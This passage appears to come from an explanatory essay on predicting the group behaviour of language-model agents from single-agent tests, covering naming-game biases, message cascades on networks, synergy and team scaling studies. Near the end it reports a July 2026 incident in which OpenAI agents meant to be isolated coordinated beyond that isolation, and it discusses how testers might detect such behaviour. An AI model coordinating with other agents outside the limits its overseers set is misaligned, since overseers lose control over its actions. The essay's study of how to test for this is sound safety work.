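The group's share starts at 0.50 and rises to 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65. It reaches about 0.89 after ten rounds and keeps rising towards 1. Testing only first choices would reveal no bias, but a tester who also tried a split memory would find the 60% and could calculate the rest by hand.

The formula assumes a group so large that chance averages out. In a small group, a lucky run of Bs in the first few rounds can make B win instead. Under the same rules, A wins about 55% of the time in a group of two, 85% in a group of ten and 99% in a group of 24. Group size affects the outcome even though no agent knows how large its group is.

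If everyone chooses B, nobody remembers an A, so the group stays at B. But this consensus is unstable. If 1% of choices change to A, A's share rises to about 1.2% in the next round and keeps growing. A consensus on A is stable because a similar shift to B shrinks.

Ashery and colleagues saw something similar in groups of Llama 3.1 agents, which abandoned a settled consensus on the weaker letter without outside intervention. To overturn a consensus in groups running other models, the researchers had to add agents that always played the alternative letter. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter the group had settled on.

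### Forecasts from a table of choices

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) replaced invented rules like these with measured ones. They described each possible memory to a model and recorded the probability it gave each of two words. With two words and a memory of up to five interactions, there are only 1,365 possible memories. The resulting table is the agent's conditional response, and a program can use it to simulate thousands of agents without running the model again. Where the researchers also ran groups of real agents, the results were very similar.

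The experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B (a Qwen model) and eleven pairs of words, chosen because earlier research had found them sensitive to bias. The words served only as labels in the game. In groups of 24 agents running Llama or GPT-4o, interaction strengthened an existing preference for "Mexican" over "American". It also created a preference for "African" over "White" in agents that had started neutral, and reversed a preference for "straight" over "gay".

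Agents' first choices sometimes did not predict even the direction of the collective bias. Single agents had nearly identical tendencies across the four models when choosing between "her" and "his", but groups running Qwen or Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups running GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his".

Group size also mattered. Llama's switch from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a trial with five agents would not have shown it. In most cases, the preferred word won more often as groups grew, and above some size it always won. That size was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", but around 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". An outcome that seems to depend on luck in a pilot with a few dozen agents may therefore be certain in a large deployment.

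To explain the large groups, Flint and colleagues used mean-field theory, which predicts a large population by letting each member respond to the average state of the others. Their equation is

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

where xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. Every interaction takes an agent out of its old state, which gives the first term, and puts it into a new one, which gives the sum. All the values of P come from the table of measured choices.

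The population stops changing at a fixed point, where

xₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

for every k. Nearly all the fixed points that the researchers found were the two in which every agent remembers only one word. They then calculated whether a small disturbance would grow or shrink. For most models and word pairs, either consensus on the preferred word was stable and consensus on the other word was not, as in the toy population, or both were stable. GPT-4o and Phi-4 had two stable consensuses for all eleven pairs. The outcome in such cases depends on where the group starts, and large groups of agents with empty memories all start from nearly the same place, so they all finish in the same place too.

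The equation also explains why some groups never agreed. When Llama agents chose between "less" and "more", consensus on either word was unstable, so large simulated groups kept using both.

This is a success for the bottom-up approach, if we treat whole agents as the parts. Schmickl's mean-field models of the Game of Life did well only after he fitted them to simulations of the grid, whereas every number here came from testing one agent at a time. But the method doesn't examine the model's internals, so it can't explain why Llama treats Q and M differently. The conditions were also favourable, because the agents were identical, had two choices and were paired at random.

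### When the number of contacts matters

In most social networks, some members have far more contacts than others, and an agent may react differently depending on how many it has. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, studied how this affects the spread of social media posts. They built three types of artificial network, each with 1,000 agents running Mistral 7B, a small open model. Two types had random links, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. The third had an average of nearly six contacts per agent and included a few highly connected agents, or hubs.

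A cascade begins when the researchers make a random fraction of the agents post the same message. Each of their contacts then receives a prompt with the message and a count of the peers who support it, such as "2 out of 10 of the peers you follow", and must answer yes or no to sharing it. An agent that declines is asked again if more of its contacts share the message. The cascade ends when a round produces no new sharers. Two of the four messages concerned migration, one gun rights and one defunding the police.

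To measure the conditional response, the researchers queried the model 200 times for every combination of message, number of contacts and number of sharing contacts. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared, the probability that it would share was at most 0.01 for any message. When 20 of its 100 contacts had shared, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the message. The fraction is one fifth in both cases. In general, agents with many contacts needed a smaller fraction of them to share before they were more likely than not to share themselves:

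| Number of contacts | Fraction needed, across the four messages |
|---|---|
| 20 | 28% to 34% |
| 50 | 18% to 29% |
| 152 | 8% to 12% |

Which message it was affected sharing most among agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the message, the agent shared it 82% of the time if it was the gun rights message and at most 23% of the time if it was any of the others.

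Baumann and Starnini predicted the cascades from these measurements in two steps. First, they allowed for repeated requests. Let f(m, k) be the probability that an agent shares when asked once, with m of its k contacts already sharing. An agent with m sharing contacts has had up to m chances, so

probability that it has shared = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

For example, if an agent's probabilities of sharing at three successive requests were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, its probability of having shared by the third would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.

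The second step uses mean-field theory for networks. Let s be the share of agents that post the message at the start, and q the probability that the agent at the end of a randomly chosen link has shared it. Then

q = s + (1 − s) × A(q)

where A(q) is the average probability that such an agent has come to share, given that each of its other contacts has shared with probability q. The average gives more weight to agents with many contacts, because more links lead to them. The calculation starts with q at zero and repeats until q stops changing. It may stop at a low value, in which case the message reaches few agents. Raising s slightly can remove that stopping point, and q then climbs until most of the network has shared. This is a tipping point.

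The predictions, including the tipping points, closely matched full simulations in which the model made every decision. On the networks with hubs, for instance, the share of initial posters needed to reach half the agents ranged from 5.6% to 14.7%, depending on the message.

This close match is less impressive than it sounds, because the agents had no memory and their prompts differed only in the message and the two numbers, so the measured response described them completely. Baumann and Starnini call the agreement expected. The failure of cruder measurements is more informative.

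One forecast averaged the probability of sharing over all numbers of contacts, treating 2 sharers among 10 contacts the same as 20 among 100. On the networks with hubs, only 11% of agents had ten or more contacts, but contact counts in that range carried 94% of the weight in the average. As a result, the forecast wrongly predicted that every message would spread across the network from almost no initial posters. On the sparsest network, it underestimated the spread of the gun rights message. It put the probability of sharing when one of three contacts had shared at 0.45, while the measured value was 0.82, and it missed a cascade that grew from about 1.6% of agents to 73%.

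The error remained when the researchers weighted each number of contacts by how common it was. It also remained when they used the response of an agent in one large group, as earlier studies had done. When they applied that response according to the fraction of contacts sharing, every message spread from the smallest start they tried, but when they applied it according to the number of contacts sharing, the messages hardly spread.

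Averaging causes no error when all agents have the same number of contacts. In networks with an average of seven contacts per agent, making the numbers of contacts more unequal raised the average error in the predicted final size of a cascade from zero to between 17 and 30 percentage points. The shape of the network alone was not enough to correct a forecast, because the size and direction of the error also depended on the message.

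These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model, one prompt and four messages, with yes-or-no choices and no memory. The networks had few groups of mutual contacts, unlike most real networks. Contrary to the main finding, the message about the police spread slightly more easily on both types of random network than the detailed response predicted, and the simulations were closer to the averaged forecast.

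### Information that no member carries

Testing one agent in many situations can reveal how it responds to others. Observing one member of a running group may reveal much less, because the group can carry information that no member carries alone. Researchers call this synergy. For example, if two people each toss a coin, we have to see both coins to know whether they match, and seeing only one gives us no information about this. The opposite of synergy is redundancy, where each member carries the same information.

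Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested for synergy in groups of agents. One of the tests uses the score

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where V is some property of the group, Xₖ is the behaviour of agent k, and I(a; b) is the number of bits of information that a gives about b. A positive score suggests that the group as a whole predicts its next state better than its members do.

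Suppose two agents choose heads or tails at random, except that they always match if they matched in the previous round and always differ if they differed. Whether they match in one round perfectly predicts whether they match in the next, which gives 1 bit of information. Neither agent's choice alone helps predict this, so S is 1. Now suppose both agents always make the same choice and never change it. Either agent's choice perfectly predicts the group's next choice, so S subtracts the same bit twice and equals 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Sas and colleagues corrected this double-counting, which means that a negative S doesn't rule out synergy.

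Riedl's agents played a guessing game in groups of ten. Each agent proposed a number, and the total had to match a hidden target. The agents could not communicate or see one another's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten guess 12 when the target is 100, they learn that their total is too high. If they all then drop to 8, the total will be too low, and it may alternate between too high and too low for a long time. They do better if some keep their guesses the same while others adjust.

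Each of the three conditions had 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona with a name, an occupation and values. In the third, agents had personas and were told to think about what the other agents might do.

Riedl compared each group's score with scores calculated from shuffled versions of its data. Only about 3.5% of groups had a significant score at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. But a test that pooled all the groups was highly significant, and scores corrected for small samples were above zero in all three conditions. This could happen if most groups had a small effect in the same direction. The results are evidence of a weak tendency towards synergy across many groups, but they don't show that any particular group had it.

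The instruction to think about others changed how the groups behaved. Sets of three agents became better predictors of the group's next error, and more groups contained agents with distinct, lasting roles. But three agents predicted the error no better than the best pair among them, so there was no sign that the coordination needed three agents at once. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both tended to do better. Riedl did not compare the groups with a single agent, so the study doesn't show that working in a group helped.

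Even strong synergy could, in principle, be forecast from the behaviour of single agents. Each agent in this game responded to its instructions and to feedback given to the whole group, so someone who had measured how agents adjust after each sequence of feedback could simulate ten of them and reproduce any synergy between them.

### Teams that share a task

Developers mostly combine agents to get work done, and want to know whether a team will do better than one agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and a way of organising the work. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which developers have since replaced with stronger ones, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

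- Independent: the agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together without checking them.
- Centralised: one agent divides up the work, then reviews and combines the results.
- Decentralised: the agents discuss the task with one another until they agree.
- Hybrid: one agent coordinates the work, but the others can also exchange messages.

The researchers gave single agents and teams the same tools and matched their total computing budgets. On five of the six benchmarks, the teams' average results ranged as follows:

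| Task | Single agent's score | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. For financial analysis, +80.8% means the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Across all benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%.

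Judging from records of the runs, the results probably differ so much because financial questions can be divided among agents more usefully than Minecraft tasks. For a financial question, one agent could study regulation and news while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, though neither job needed a separate agent. The budget was fixed, so the messages between agents left less of it for the task itself.

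Kim and colleagues also measured error amplification, which they estimated from the records of the runs as the extra work caused by coordination failures. Compared with a single agent, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The difference in failure rates was much smaller. Independent teams completed 37.0% of tasks on average and single agents 46.6%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. The lower amplification figure for centralised teams suggests that having one agent check the others' work contains errors. But error amplification did not significantly predict performance once the researchers had allowed for other measures of coordination, such as efficiency.

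Their forecasting formula uses the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. They repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of the configurations and tested it on the rest. It accounted for about 37% of the variation in the held-out scores (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler formula, using only capability and the number of tools and agents, reached 0.360. Measuring coordination therefore added very little to the forecast.

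The full formula was much better at ranking designs. It picked the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a method that used only the model's capability and 20% for random choice. A formula can rank designs correctly even when its predicted scores are wrong. Suppose it predicts 45% for a single agent and 35% for a team, and the true scores are 70% and 50%. Both predictions are far too low, but the single agent is still correctly ranked first. Anything that makes a task easier or harder by the same amount for every design makes the predicted scores less accurate without changing the ranking.

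A ranking is enough for a developer who has already decided to automate a task and must choose a design, but it does not show whether that design is safe, since even the best of five may fail too often. The 87% was also measured on held-out configurations, not held-out benchmarks, so the formula had almost certainly been fitted to other models' results on the same tasks. We should expect it to do less well on a new kind of task.

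Kim and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This fits their results for financial analysis, where single agents scored 34.9% and teams did better, and for Minecraft, where single agents scored 56.8% and teams did worse. It doesn't fit their results for office tasks, where single agents scored 62.9% and decentralised teams did slightly better, or for command-line tasks, where single agents scored 34.4% and centralised teams did 19.2% worse. They also calculated the threshold using an estimated effect of team size that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Extra agents may tend to help less when a single agent already does well, but 45% is only a rough guide to when they stop helping.

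### What a test of one agent would have to measure

The researchers designed the teams in these experiments, but agents can also form groups that nobody planned. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another coordinated and achieved things that none of them could have done alone. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later investigated the incident.

Testing a single agent could have given warning of this behaviour only if the test had included other agents or convincing imitations of them. Testers would have needed to measure how likely an agent is to reply to an unexpected message from another agent, and to join an activity that others have already started. The studies of naming games and networks suggest that the likelihood of joining could depend on how many others have joined, how many the agent can see, and what has happened to it so far.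 For example, an agent might almost never join an activity with one participant but usually join one with twenty.

Testers can measure these responses one agent at a time by writing the other agents' messages themselves. Flint and colleagues essentially did this, as did Baumann and Starnini. The method is much safer than releasing a large group of agents to see what happens.

The difficulty is the number of situations. With two words and five remembered interactions, there are 1,365 possible memories, which a computer can work through quickly. Ten words would give more than ten billion. Counting contacts takes less work, but Baumann and Starnini still needed about two million queries for just two numbers and a single message. Testers can't list every situation for agents that write freely to one another, so they have to find a few variables that capture most of what matters, which is a form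 of coarse-graining.

Baumann and Starnini propose a way to find these variables. Testers would start with a simple description of how an agent responds, use it to predict what a group will do, and compare the prediction with a simulation of the full group. They would add variables, such as the agent's persona or its history, one at a time until the two agree. The result would be the shortest description of an agent that predicts the group well enough, though testers would still have to run groups to find it. The description is useful if it then also predicts larger groups or different networks, as a measured response can when it covers every number of contacts that agents have there.

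Reading agents' messages to one another could help testers choose the variables. In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) argue that groups of language-model agents are unusual among complex systems because they communicate in ordinary language, which lets researchers read the exchanges and question the agents. This is an advantage over studying flocks or cells, but an agent's explanation may leave out what influenced it, and some group behaviour is invisible in any single message. In the naming game, agents exchanged only single letters, and the bias towards M showed up only when researchers counted thousands of choices and sorted them by history.
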